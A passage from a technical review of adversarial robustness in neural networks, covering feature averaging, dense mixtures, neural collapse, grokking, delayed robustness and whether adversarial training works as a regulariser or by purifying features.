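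The correct cluster's centre has twice the weight of the other centres in its class, which is enough to tell the clusters apart. But each neuron still contains the class average, and in the 100-cluster example a perturbation of length 20 reverses the two-class answer. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so its implicit bias favours robustness in this case.

Experiments on real images gave similar but less conclusive results. Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They replaced the final layer of a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a two-layer network and trained only those two layers. With two labels, each neuron was about equally aligned with the mean activations of all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels, each aligned mainly with one class. They separately trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with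 ten labels were more accurate under $\ell_2$ PGD attacks on the two-class task than those trained with two.

These tests add up the raw scores of the ten outputs, whereas the theorem adds up probabilities. In the 100-cluster example, adding raw scores gives the network in the middle row of the table, which fails at a length of 14. The theorem therefore doesn't predict much of the gain in these tests. Ten labels also give the network more information about each image, which could help in other ways.

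Networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 have almost no robust accuracy even though the training uses ten labels, so averaging across classes can't explain their fragility. Averaging within a class might explain it if "dog" covers many separate patterns, but testing this would require labels for those patterns. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels for object parts made image classifiers more robust.

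Min and Vidal keep the original labels but, on similar clustered data, replace the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises its output to a power. Neurons then tend to learn individual cluster centres, and the classifier withstands attacks of a constant size, whereas a classifier trained by gradient flow with a plain ReLU fails against small ones.

The power probably helps in two ways. During training, the gradient for $z^3$ is proportional to $z^2$, so the cluster that activates a neuron most strongly has the greatest influence on it, and a small initial lead grows. After training, the power suppresses weak activations. Cubing the outputs of the neurons in the middle row of the table raises the shortest successful perturbation from 14 to 71 without any thresholds. Cubing distorts the answer in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, but it is harmless here because each input belongs to only one cluster.

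### Averaging compared with collapse and dense mixtures

Neural collapse describes activations on the training data, while averaging and dense mixtures describe weights.

| | Neural collapse | Feature averaging | Dense mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | All training images of a class share one point | Each neuron contains equal parts of all its class's patterns | Each neuron has one main pattern and faint traces of the others |
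| Cosine of a neuron with its closest pattern | Not determined | 0.14 (50 patterns per class) | 0.96 (10,000 patterns) |
| Possible in a robust network | Yes | Not with many separate patterns per class | Not if the traces are strong enough to exploit |

In the cluster example, averaging produces collapse because an averaged neuron gives nearly the same output for all 50 clusters of its class, so the whole class lands on almost one point in the hidden layer. The robust network with one neuron per cluster sends each class to 50 different points and has no variability collapse. Adding a layer that sums the 50 neurons of each class would produce collapse without making this network more fragile. The amount of collapse in the last layer therefore doesn't show whether the layers below average their patterns or keep them separate.

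Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove that training can produce collapse in much the same way. They assume that the inner product of two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't. Gradient flow from small initial weights then aligns all the active neurons for class $k$ with the direction $u_k$ that maximises the smallest inner product with the inputs of that class. If those inputs were equally long and perpendicular to one another, a case just outside the theorem's assumptions, $u_k$ would point along their average.

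This theorem proves an incomplete form of collapse, in which the activations of a class lie on one line but can differ in length. The class means are perpendicular because ReLU activations are never negative, and they form a simplex only after rescaling to equal length and subtracting the overall mean. The proof does not require weight decay, so implicit bias alone can produce this weaker form of collapse.

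Nearly the same attack works against averaged features and dense mixtures. In the cluster model, the attacker moves the input along $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$, where $y_j$ is the label of cluster $j$, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's model along $\sum_j w^*_j M_j$. Both directions add up every pattern in the data, with signs given by the labels. Removing the dense mixture from a neuron leaves it detecting one pattern, but an averaged neuron has no main pattern to keep, so adversarial training would have to rebuild it.

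We can use this difference to compare the two accounts with existing experiments. A neuron that averages $n$ perpendicular patterns equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with each of them, which is 0.71 for two patterns and lower for more. If adversarial training split such neurons into single patterns, the cosine between each neuron's weights before and after should be at most 0.71. Allen-Zhu and Li reported cosines consistent with purification, which they suggest gives values above 0.8. This favours dense mixtures, at least in the layers they tested, but doesn't exclude averages that adversarial training leaves in place.

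Collapse also changes which neurons are active for each class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets until they collapsed. By the end, for an average class, between 24% and 56% of the neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive on every training image. At least half of the layer's neurons were inactive for some classes and active for others.

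Within a class, the correlations between neurons also became less consistent across random halves of the images, even as NC1 fell. The measure itself may explain part of this, because a correlation ignores how much the activations vary. Once a class has nearly collapsed, the correlations describe only the tiny differences that remain.

A neuron that is silent for many classes is more class-selective, but not necessarily purer. In the 100-cluster example, the class selectivity index is about 1 for both the averaged neuron and the neuron that detects a single cluster. Class selectivity can therefore rise during collapse whether neurons average many patterns or separate them.

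## Whether features become purer and simpler as ordinary training goes on

Neural collapse makes the last layer more orderly late in training, but it doesn't show whether the underlying features are pure. Studies that track networks across checkpoints find that the function a network computes becomes more complex for much of an ordinary training run. Late in training, however, some networks lose memorised components, and some become simpler around their training examples and more robust to small adversarial perturbations. These studies provide the least evidence about purity in the strict sense, because they don't measure dense mixtures.

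### Simple functions come first

Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether a network's early predictions match those of a simpler model. The task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The simpler models were convolutional networks built like the first 2, 4 or 6 layers of the full network.

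Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If $F$ is the full network's prediction, $G$ the simple model's and $Y$ the label, then

$$\mu_Y(F;G) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid G)$$

is the part of the full network's information about the label that the simple model also has. For example, suppose that both models are 75% accurate on two equally common classes, so that each prediction carries 0.19 bits about the label. If they make the same mistakes, they share all 0.19 bits. If their mistakes are independent, they share only 0.05.

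Early in training, the simple model accounted for nearly all of the full network's information. The information the two shared then levelled off while the full network kept improving. It stayed level even when the network began to overfit, so later training added to the simple function without erasing it.

In this experiment, simplicity falls as training goes on. The experiment measures only predictions, so it can't show whether the features behind them are pure. Kalimeris and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear, and the number of layers is only a stand-in.

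Later work found a similar order in the statistics that networks use from their data. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), networks begin with simple statistics, such as averages and pairwise correlations, and use more complicated ones later. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes an even simpler early stage, in which the network ignores the input and always gives the best single answer.

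In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) offer a theory of the order in which networks learn features. They conjecture that the time to learn a function that depends on only a few of its $d$ inputs grows roughly as $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap},\,2)}$, where the leap is the largest number of new inputs the network must discover at once. With inputs of $\pm 1$, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input to those before it. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants, the first function would take about 10,000 steps to learn and the second about 1,000,000. They prove a version for two-layer networks on Gaussian data, in which training picks up the relevant inputs in stages. The theory describes when the main features appear, but not how many faint traces come with them.

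### How a network sheds what it memorised

Some networks fit their training data quickly but classify new data correctly only much later, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with strong weight decay. Its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

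The finished network turns each number into waves, much like the modular-addition network that Stevinson and colleagues attacked. It relies on 5 of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas memorised answers spread over many. Nanda and colleagues used this difference to define two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the five key frequencies from the output, and excluded loss is the training loss after deleting only those five. They also calculated the Gini coefficient of the weights' frequency components, which is 0 if all components are equally strong and would be 0.91 if five of the 56 were equally strong and the rest were zero.

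| Phase | Epochs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but test loss stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, the Gini coefficient rises sharply and the weights shrink |

The network had largely learned the general solution before test accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that interferes with the general one until cleanup removes it.

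Cleanup is probably the closest thing to purification that researchers have measured in ordinary training. Many small components disappear from the weights, and the features that remain are fairly pure. In the finished network, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in each of 433 neurons, out of 512.

But memorised components, unlike dense mixtures, help only on particular training pairs, so weight decay can remove them once a general solution fits the same pairs with smaller weights. A dense mixture also correlates with the label on new inputs, so gradient descent keeps adding it in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

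Cleanup was also incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all but the key frequencies from the finished network's output, its already tiny loss fell by 70%. The attacks by Stevinson and colleagues showed that a clean set of waves does not make a network robust.

Measures like restricted loss are hard to apply elsewhere. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers can compute the Gini coefficient without knowing the five key frequencies, but they still have to know that frequencies are the right dictionary, and no equivalent is known for photographs.

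Grokking is also unreliable. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), four of five networks with two layers grokked within 400,000 steps, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, but none of the five with four layers did. A network can evidently keep its memorised solution for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Robustness that appears late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported that networks trained only on unaltered images can also become robust late in training. They attacked test images with PGD throughout training. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 started to resist the attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its robust accuracy was almost equal to its clean accuracy. They called this delayed robustness, and also found it in fully connected networks on MNIST and a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

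To explain it, Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity. A ReLU network is linear within each region of the input space, and the regions meet where some neuron switches on or off. The team placed points a small distance from an image in up to 25 pairs of opposite directions, passed them through the network, and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others. A high count means many boundaries run close to the image.

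Local complexity typically fell at first, rose while the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Robustness appeared during this stage, and it appeared earlier with wider networks and more training data. Randomly labelled data delayed the change in local complexity.

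Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the average and spread of each batch, either prevented delayed robustness or considerably postponed it. Many standard image classifiers use batch normalisation, so the word "always" in the title is too strong.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Most of the evidence from Humayun and colleagues comes from a fairly weak attack. They used 100 PGD steps on MNIST but only 10 on the other datasets, with a step size of 0.0156. Ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.156, so an attack that started from the original image could not reach their two largest perturbation limits, 0.16 and 0.20.

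The robust accuracy is also suspiciously close to the clean accuracy. The smallest perturbation limit listed was 0.03, or about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that size, even the best network in the RobustBench table from about 2024 was 22 points less accurate under attack than on clean images. A small ResNet18 seems unlikely to have closed this gap without adversarial training.

Long training can weaken PGD attacks without making the network more robust. As the scores of a network trained with cross-entropy grow, the gradient on correctly classified images shrinks. Once the correct class's score exceeds all the others by more than about 100, the gradient can be exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so PGD can't use it to choose a perturbation. AutoAttack is less affected because one of its attacks rescales the scores and another uses no gradients. Humayun and colleagues report in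 an appendix that robustness to AutoAttack also rose, so the measured improvement is less likely to be purely an artefact of weakened PGD attacks.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced the rise with AutoAttack in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They found it in a fully connected network on MNIST, in a ResNet18 and vision transformers on photographs, and in language models, where they attacked the token embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text). In Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints, the rise came relatively early in training.

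However, the attacks on photographs had a size of only 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level out of 255 and a twelfth of the smallest limit that Humayun and colleagues list. The gradient attacks took 10 steps, compared with 100 in standard AutoAttack. Even standard AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Boytsov (2025) built randomised ensembles of classifiers that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 18.2% under an attack designed for them.

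Robustness to very small perturbations therefore seems to increase late in some ordinary training runs. The evidence of a similar increase for perturbations of the usual size is much weaker.

### Simpler around the data, but not necessarily purer

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the fall in local complexity to massive activations, which are a few values in a layer that are far larger than all the others. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $\langle w, x\rangle + b = 0$, and the distance from an activation vector $x$ to this boundary is

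$$\frac{|\langle w, x\rangle + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

If one entry of $x$ is huge, it can dominate the numerator and put the input far from every boundary. This provably happens if the entry sufficiently outweighs the others and every neuron gives it enough weight. These conditions are demanding. For a neuron with 200 equally large weights, the magnitude of that entry must be more than 14 times the Euclidean norm of all the other entries.

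They tested the idea by setting the largest activations to zero. "Consistency" in the table is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
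| Small language model | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |

The change in local complexity fits their explanation. The fall in consistency is harder to interpret, because removing the largest activations also lowered accuracy, and a damaged network's answers may change more easily for other reasons. A fairer control would be a different intervention that lowers accuracy by the same amount.

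Low local complexity doesn't guarantee robustness. A linear classifier has no internal boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet it is fragile on Allen-Zhu and Li's data. Local complexity also can't detect dense mixtures. In the earlier example with 10,000 patterns, the dense perturbation flipped the mixed network's answer without any neuron crossing its threshold. A network's boundaries could therefore all move away from its data while its mixtures remained.

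### What changes inside the layers

In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) study a different kind of simplicity, having fewer layers. After each epoch, they used 5% of the training data to divide the variance within classes by the variance between classes at every layer. This ratio tended to rise over training in early layers and fall in late ones. Once the ratio had kept the same trend at every layer for 15 epochs, they cut off the late layers, attached a simple classifier and continued training.

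Discarding the late layers removed between 35.2% and 94.2% of the parameters. Over 21 combinations of network and dataset, the method with a linear classifier had an average accuracy rank of 1.86, compared with 2.86 for full training, though the difference was not statistically significant. The late layers evidently weren't needed for accuracy. The main experiments didn't test robustness, and the variance ratio, like other measures of collapse, doesn't measure purity.

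Studies with sparse autoencoders come closer to following individual features. For *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features between checkpoints if their activations on the same text correlated at 0.5 or higher. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. In the smaller model, 43% of the features whose firing varied most at that point survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those whose firing varied least.

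They identified 51 long-lived features in that model, 37 of which were present after the first 1% of training. Removing all 51 raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of shorter-lived features, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The gap was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14, respectively.

The firing patterns of these features settled early, but their directions kept changing for most of training. Purification alone would have changed the directions far less. In the worked example, removing a dense mixture leaves a cosine of 0.96 between the old and new weights, whereas the early directions here had cosines with the final ones that were close to chance. The features therefore seem to have moved to new directions. The autoencoders always used exactly 32 features per token, so they couldn't measure whether the model's own representation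 became sparser.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several checkpoints but give each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, the features that mattered for grammar after 1 billion training tokens included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 286 billion tokens, they included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. In OLMo-1B, activations kept changing long after accuracy on the grammar test had mostly levelled off.

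These later features are more abstract but not clearly purer, because a neuron that fires only for "-ists" responds to one pattern, just as a preposition detector does.

A rise or fall in the number of active features could also come from the autoencoder rather than the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared dictionaries for the output weights of Pythia-160M at 32 checkpoints. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint needed many more active features than a dictionary shared by all of them, and an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones.

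Sharing a dictionary creates a different problem for measuring purity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps each feature's direction fixed across checkpoints so that researchers can compare its activity. This lets them track when a feature is used, but not whether its direction becomes purer.

### How robustness could rise while mixtures remain

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that dense mixtures persist through very long clean training. For $d = 10{,}000$ patterns, their guarantee holds for more than $10^{36}$ steps at a learning rate of 1, ignoring constants. This result seems to conflict with delayed robustness, but the two findings may concern different attack sizes.

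The dense attack in the worked example has a length of 0.15, about 15% of the length of a noiseless input. With a million patterns, the attack's length would be only 1.6% of the input's. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.0025 gives a perturbation with a length of about 0.14, or about 0.5% of the image's length of about 30. A network could learn to withstand perturbations of that size and still fail against the larger ones that exploit a mixture. Nobody knows how large a perturbation of a photograph must be to exploit a mixture.

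Late training may also remove another kind of impurity, memorised details. The theorem assumes enough examples that the network doesn't need to memorise any, but Humayun and colleagues trained their MNIST networks on only 1,000 images. If delayed robustness comes from losing memorised details, it should arrive earlier with more data and later with random labels, which is roughly what they found. Dense mixtures would remain, because they don't come from memorising. But weight decay drives the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed, while delayed robustness appears without weight decay, so the two can't have exactly the same cause.

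A deep network also differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network in that training can keep adjusting all of its layers. These adjustments may cancel the effect of the network's mixtures without removing them.

Researchers could test this directly on synthetic data with a known dictionary. They could train Allen-Zhu and Li's network on a small sample and, at each checkpoint, record the strength of the traces and the robust accuracy at several attack sizes. If late training removes only memorised details, robustness to small attacks should rise while the traces remain, and the network should still fail when attacks are large enough to exploit the traces.

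## Telling purification apart from regularisation

Robust networks tend to be easier to interpret, and networks trained to be easier to interpret tend to be more robust. Purification explains this connection, since removing dense mixtures should improve both robustness and interpretability. The rival explanation is that regularisation produces both, and that adversarial training is just a strong regulariser. Purer features would then accompany robustness without causing it. This explanation also easily accounts for the drop in clean accuracy under adversarial training, because any strong regulariser can lower accuracy, whereas removing faint mixtures shouldn't.

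### Adversarial training as a penalty

For a linear classifier, adversarial training is exactly a form of regularisation. The classifier's score is $\langle w, x\rangle$, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle})$. The attacker wants to lower the margin, $y\langle w, x\rangle$. Among perturbations of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$, the most damaging is $-\varepsilon\, y\, w/\|w\|$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Adversarial training therefore minimises

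$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\left(y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_2\right)\right)\right).$$

The perturbation no longer appears in this formula, so one could train the classifier without computing an attack. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the same argument gives $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, in place of $\|w\|_2$.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) proves from this formula that the attack adds at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$ to the loss. The actual increase depends on the margin. If $\varepsilon\|w\| = 1$, the loss rises from 5.01 to 6.00 at a margin of $-5$, from 0.69 to 1.31 at a margin of 0, and from 0.007 to 0.018 at a margin of 5. The increase nearly vanishes once the classifier is confidently right, whereas the weight-decay penalty for a given $w$ is the same at every margin.

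For a network, the equivalence holds only approximately. If the perturbation is small, the loss changes by about $\langle \nabla_x L, \delta\rangle$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient. This gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2,$$

so adversarial training with small attacks is close to clean training with a penalty on the input gradient. At the usual attack sizes, the approximation misses something. If the loss were linear within the limit, one-step FGSM would do as much damage as twenty steps of PGD, but it did clearly less to the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

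Random noise leads to a similar penalty. Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value of a linear model trained with squared error increases the average loss by $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that noise also acts as a gradient penalty in non-linear models, in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. The noise also has to be small.

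Noise is an inefficient way to apply this pressure, though. It typically shifts a linear score by $\sigma\|w\|$, while an attack of length $\varepsilon$ shifts it by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. To match the attack, $\sigma$ must equal $\varepsilon$, which gives the noise a total length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$ for an input with $D$ values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 55 times the length of the attack.

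### Why weight decay is different

Weight decay shrinks every weight regardless of its effect on the output, whereas a gradient penalty acts only on weights that make the output sensitive to the input. In a linear model trained with squared error, the input gradient is the weight vector $w$, so penalising its squared length is the same as weight decay. In a network with hidden neurons, the two penalties can differ a lot.

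In the earlier worked example with 10,000 patterns, the dense mixture makes up only 7% of a neuron's squared weight. But the gradient of the score is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. The mixtures in these vectors all point the same way, so their sum grows faster than that of the main patterns, which are perpendicular to one another.

| | Pure network | Mixed network | Reduction from removing the mixtures |
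|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of one neuron's weights | 1.00 | 1.08 | 7% |
| Squared length of the score's input gradient | 27.5 | 88.7 | 69% |

A gradient penalty therefore strongly favours removing the mixtures, even if training never uses an attack. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, such a penalty could work by purifying the features, so purification and gradient regularisation are not strict alternatives. Under the regularisation hypothesis, however, purity itself does not matter, so equally strong regularisation should give the same robustness whether or not the features become purer.

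### What each explanation predicts

The example also suggests that random noise should purify features poorly. To match the first-order effect of the earlier attack, which had length 0.15, the noise would have to change the strength of every pattern by about 0.15. A pattern that is present has strength 0.19, and the neurons' threshold is 0.1. The noise alone would push about a quarter of the neurons for absent patterns above 0.1 and another quarter below $-0.1$, where these two-sided neurons also respond. A network could hardly learn the task with this much noise. Weaker noise is practical but does much less to discourage the mixtures.

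| Training method | If purity causes robustness | If both are side effects of regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | No gain, because mixtures shrink no faster than main features | Purer features and more robustness, up to some strength |
| Random noise | Smaller gains than from attacks at the same clean accuracy | Gains in both, in line with the strength of the regularisation |
| Gradient penalty | Gains in robustness only if the features become purer | Gains in robustness, whatever happens to purity |
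| Adversarial training | Gains in both, including beyond the first-order penalty | Gains in both, like those from an equally strong gradient penalty |

The weight-decay row separates the explanations most clearly, at least if "regularisation" means regularisation in general. The gradient-penalty row can separate them only if someone measures purity as well as robustness.

### More weight decay, more interference

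Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay and no artificial bottleneck. The networks represented each image with 384 numbers, but these representations varied mainly along a few directions. The researchers defined the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They then measured how well interference between classes predicted the form of attacks, as in their bottleneck experiment.

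| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between interference and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Interference predicted attacks much better as weight decay increased. If weight decay purified features, one would expect the opposite. This is evidence against weight decay as a general purifier, but it applies only to impurity due to shared dimensions, because the experiment doesn't measure dense mixtures.

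The correlation describes the form of attacks, not robust accuracy, and Stevinson and colleagues report neither clean nor robust accuracy for these networks. Robust accuracy can't safely be inferred from the correlation, because in their bottleneck experiment the correlation rose sharply while robust accuracy barely changed. The suggestion that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities is plausible, but these correlations alone don't establish it.

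The effective dimension also can't be the whole explanation, because a network with an explicit five-dimensional bottleneck had a correlation of 0.59, lower than the 0.79 for the weight-decay network with an effective dimension of 8. Strong weight decay presumably changes more than the number of dimensions in use.

### Regularisation that makes networks more fragile

Unlike the weight-decay experiment, Barsbey and colleagues' work includes robustness measurements, in this case for regularisers that make a network easier to compress. Some of these regularisers concentrate a layer's weights in a few neurons. Others concentrate them in a few singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs along different perpendicular directions.

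Concentration can make a network much more sensitive without increasing the weight decay penalty. Suppose a layer has 400 singular values, all equal to 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of their squares, which is 400. A layer with four singular values of 10 and the rest zero has the same penalty, but it stretches a perturbation ten times as much if an attacker finds one of those four directions.

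To isolate this effect, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST. They penalised the sum of the singular values of the hidden layer's weight matrix and rescaled the matrix after every training step to keep its overall size fixed. As the penalty increased, robust accuracy fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations also aligned more closely with the matrix's dominant directions and moved the hidden activations further, as the explanation predicts.

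The loss of robustness can be large even when clean accuracy hardly changes. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained Swin Transformer, an image classifier, on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that favours a few dominant neurons. Going from no penalty to the strongest one lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5% and robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3%. In other networks, adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the compressible ones remained less robust than the rest.

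The type of regularisation matters as well as its strength. A standard penalty on whole neurons slightly improved a ResNet18's robustness at very low strength but harmed it at higher strengths. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty makes the weights smaller, which helps, but also more concentrated, which hurts. A penalty on individual weights partly offset the harm from dominant neurons, but not the harm from dominant singular values.

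They also compared concentrated weights with weights that were merely larger. Both made a network more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to each image, but concentrated weights also made it more vulnerable to universal ones. Dense mixtures make a network vulnerable to universal perturbations too, but they do so because they consist of many faint traces rather than a few strong directions. Universal perturbations are therefore not a reliable sign of dense mixtures.

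These results rule out the broadest form of the rival explanation, that regularisation in general produces robustness. Some common forms of regularisation reduce robustness. The narrower claim that penalising the input gradient produces robustness has much better support.

### Robustness without attacks in training

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that a penalty on the input gradient is competitive with standard adversarial training. Penalising a gradient normally requires differentiating twice, which is slow for large networks. The method avoids this by estimating the gradient's size from the change in the loss over a small step. Training robust ImageNet classifiers this way took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

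Similar results have been misleading before. Some earlier defences also made gradients small, but only by hiding them from the attacker. A network can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away, so a gradient attack fails even though the network is still fragile.

The results in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they include tests with AutoAttack, which doesn't rely only on gradients. A Swin Transformer trained normally on ImageNet had 84.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at every attack size tested. When trained with a gradient penalty computed only on natural images, it became robust, and fairly so even to large perturbations. It was slightly more accurate on clean images than a leading adversarially trained network, and its training took 60% as much compute as adversarial training with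 three-step PGD.

So a network doesn't need to see attacked images to become robust. This supports the view of adversarial training as a gradient penalty, but it doesn't refute purification, because a gradient penalty should also tend to remove dense mixtures. Measuring the mixtures before and after applying the penalty would show whether it purified the features or only regularised the network.

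### Readable gradients from random noise

The evidence that regularisation also makes networks more interpretable comes mainly from pictures of input gradients. An input gradient has one value for each pixel value of the image and shows which changes would raise the score of a class. It looks like noise in ordinary networks, but in adversarially trained ones it often outlines the object, and repeatedly changing an image in the gradient's direction makes it resemble the chosen class. Researchers call these gradients perceptually aligned.

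Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks trained without any attacks. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x + \eta)\right].$$

The average comes with a guarantee. If the smoothed network gives its top class a score $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, no perturbation shorter than

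$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can change the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, this length is 0.64. The noise itself has a length of about 194 on an ImageNet photograph of standard size, so the guarantee covers attacks about 300 times shorter than the noise.

One experiment used an existing ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, changing images in 300 steps to raise the score of a chosen class. An ordinary network produced grainy images, whereas the smoothed ResNet-50 produced recognisable objects, although these often lacked overall coherence. The changes tended to form a single object when the noise was strong, and were scattered features of the class when it was weak.

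Averaging may have contributed to the clarity of these pictures. Each step used the mean gradient over 20 noisy copies, which cancels some of the graininess regardless of what the network has learned. When Kaur and colleagues used a single copy, the images looked only slightly worse. But each of the 300 steps drew fresh noise, so the process still averaged over 300 samples. Generating the same pictures from an ordinarily trained network, with the same noise averaging, would show how much the training contributed.

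*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment effect from the loss on noisy inputs, which gives a mathematical reason to expect some contribution from training.

### Why different methods give similar gradients

Srinivas and colleagues replaced visual judgement with a measurement. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing, a smoothness penalty or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They then scored how similar each classifier's gradient looked to a reference from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which small changes would make an image more typical of its class.

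With every method, similarity rose with stronger regularisation, peaked at an intermediate level, and then declined as clean accuracy fell steeply. Adversarial training followed much the same pattern as the other methods, as the regularisation hypothesis predicts.

Their explanation divides the gradient into two perpendicular parts. The on-manifold part points along directions in which natural images vary, and the off-manifold part covers everything else. For a gradient penalty of strength $\lambda$, the training objective becomes

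$$\mathbb{E}\left[L + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2\right].$$

A network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell classes apart, so reducing it raises the loss on natural images. Off-manifold sensitivity doesn't help with this, so training can remove it with little increase in loss. The remaining gradient then resembles natural image content. Consistent with this, Srinivas and colleagues found that off-manifold sensitivity fell first in their networks, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Accuracy fell once on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall. They had to estimate the on-manifold directions with an autoencoder, and they acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training works this way.

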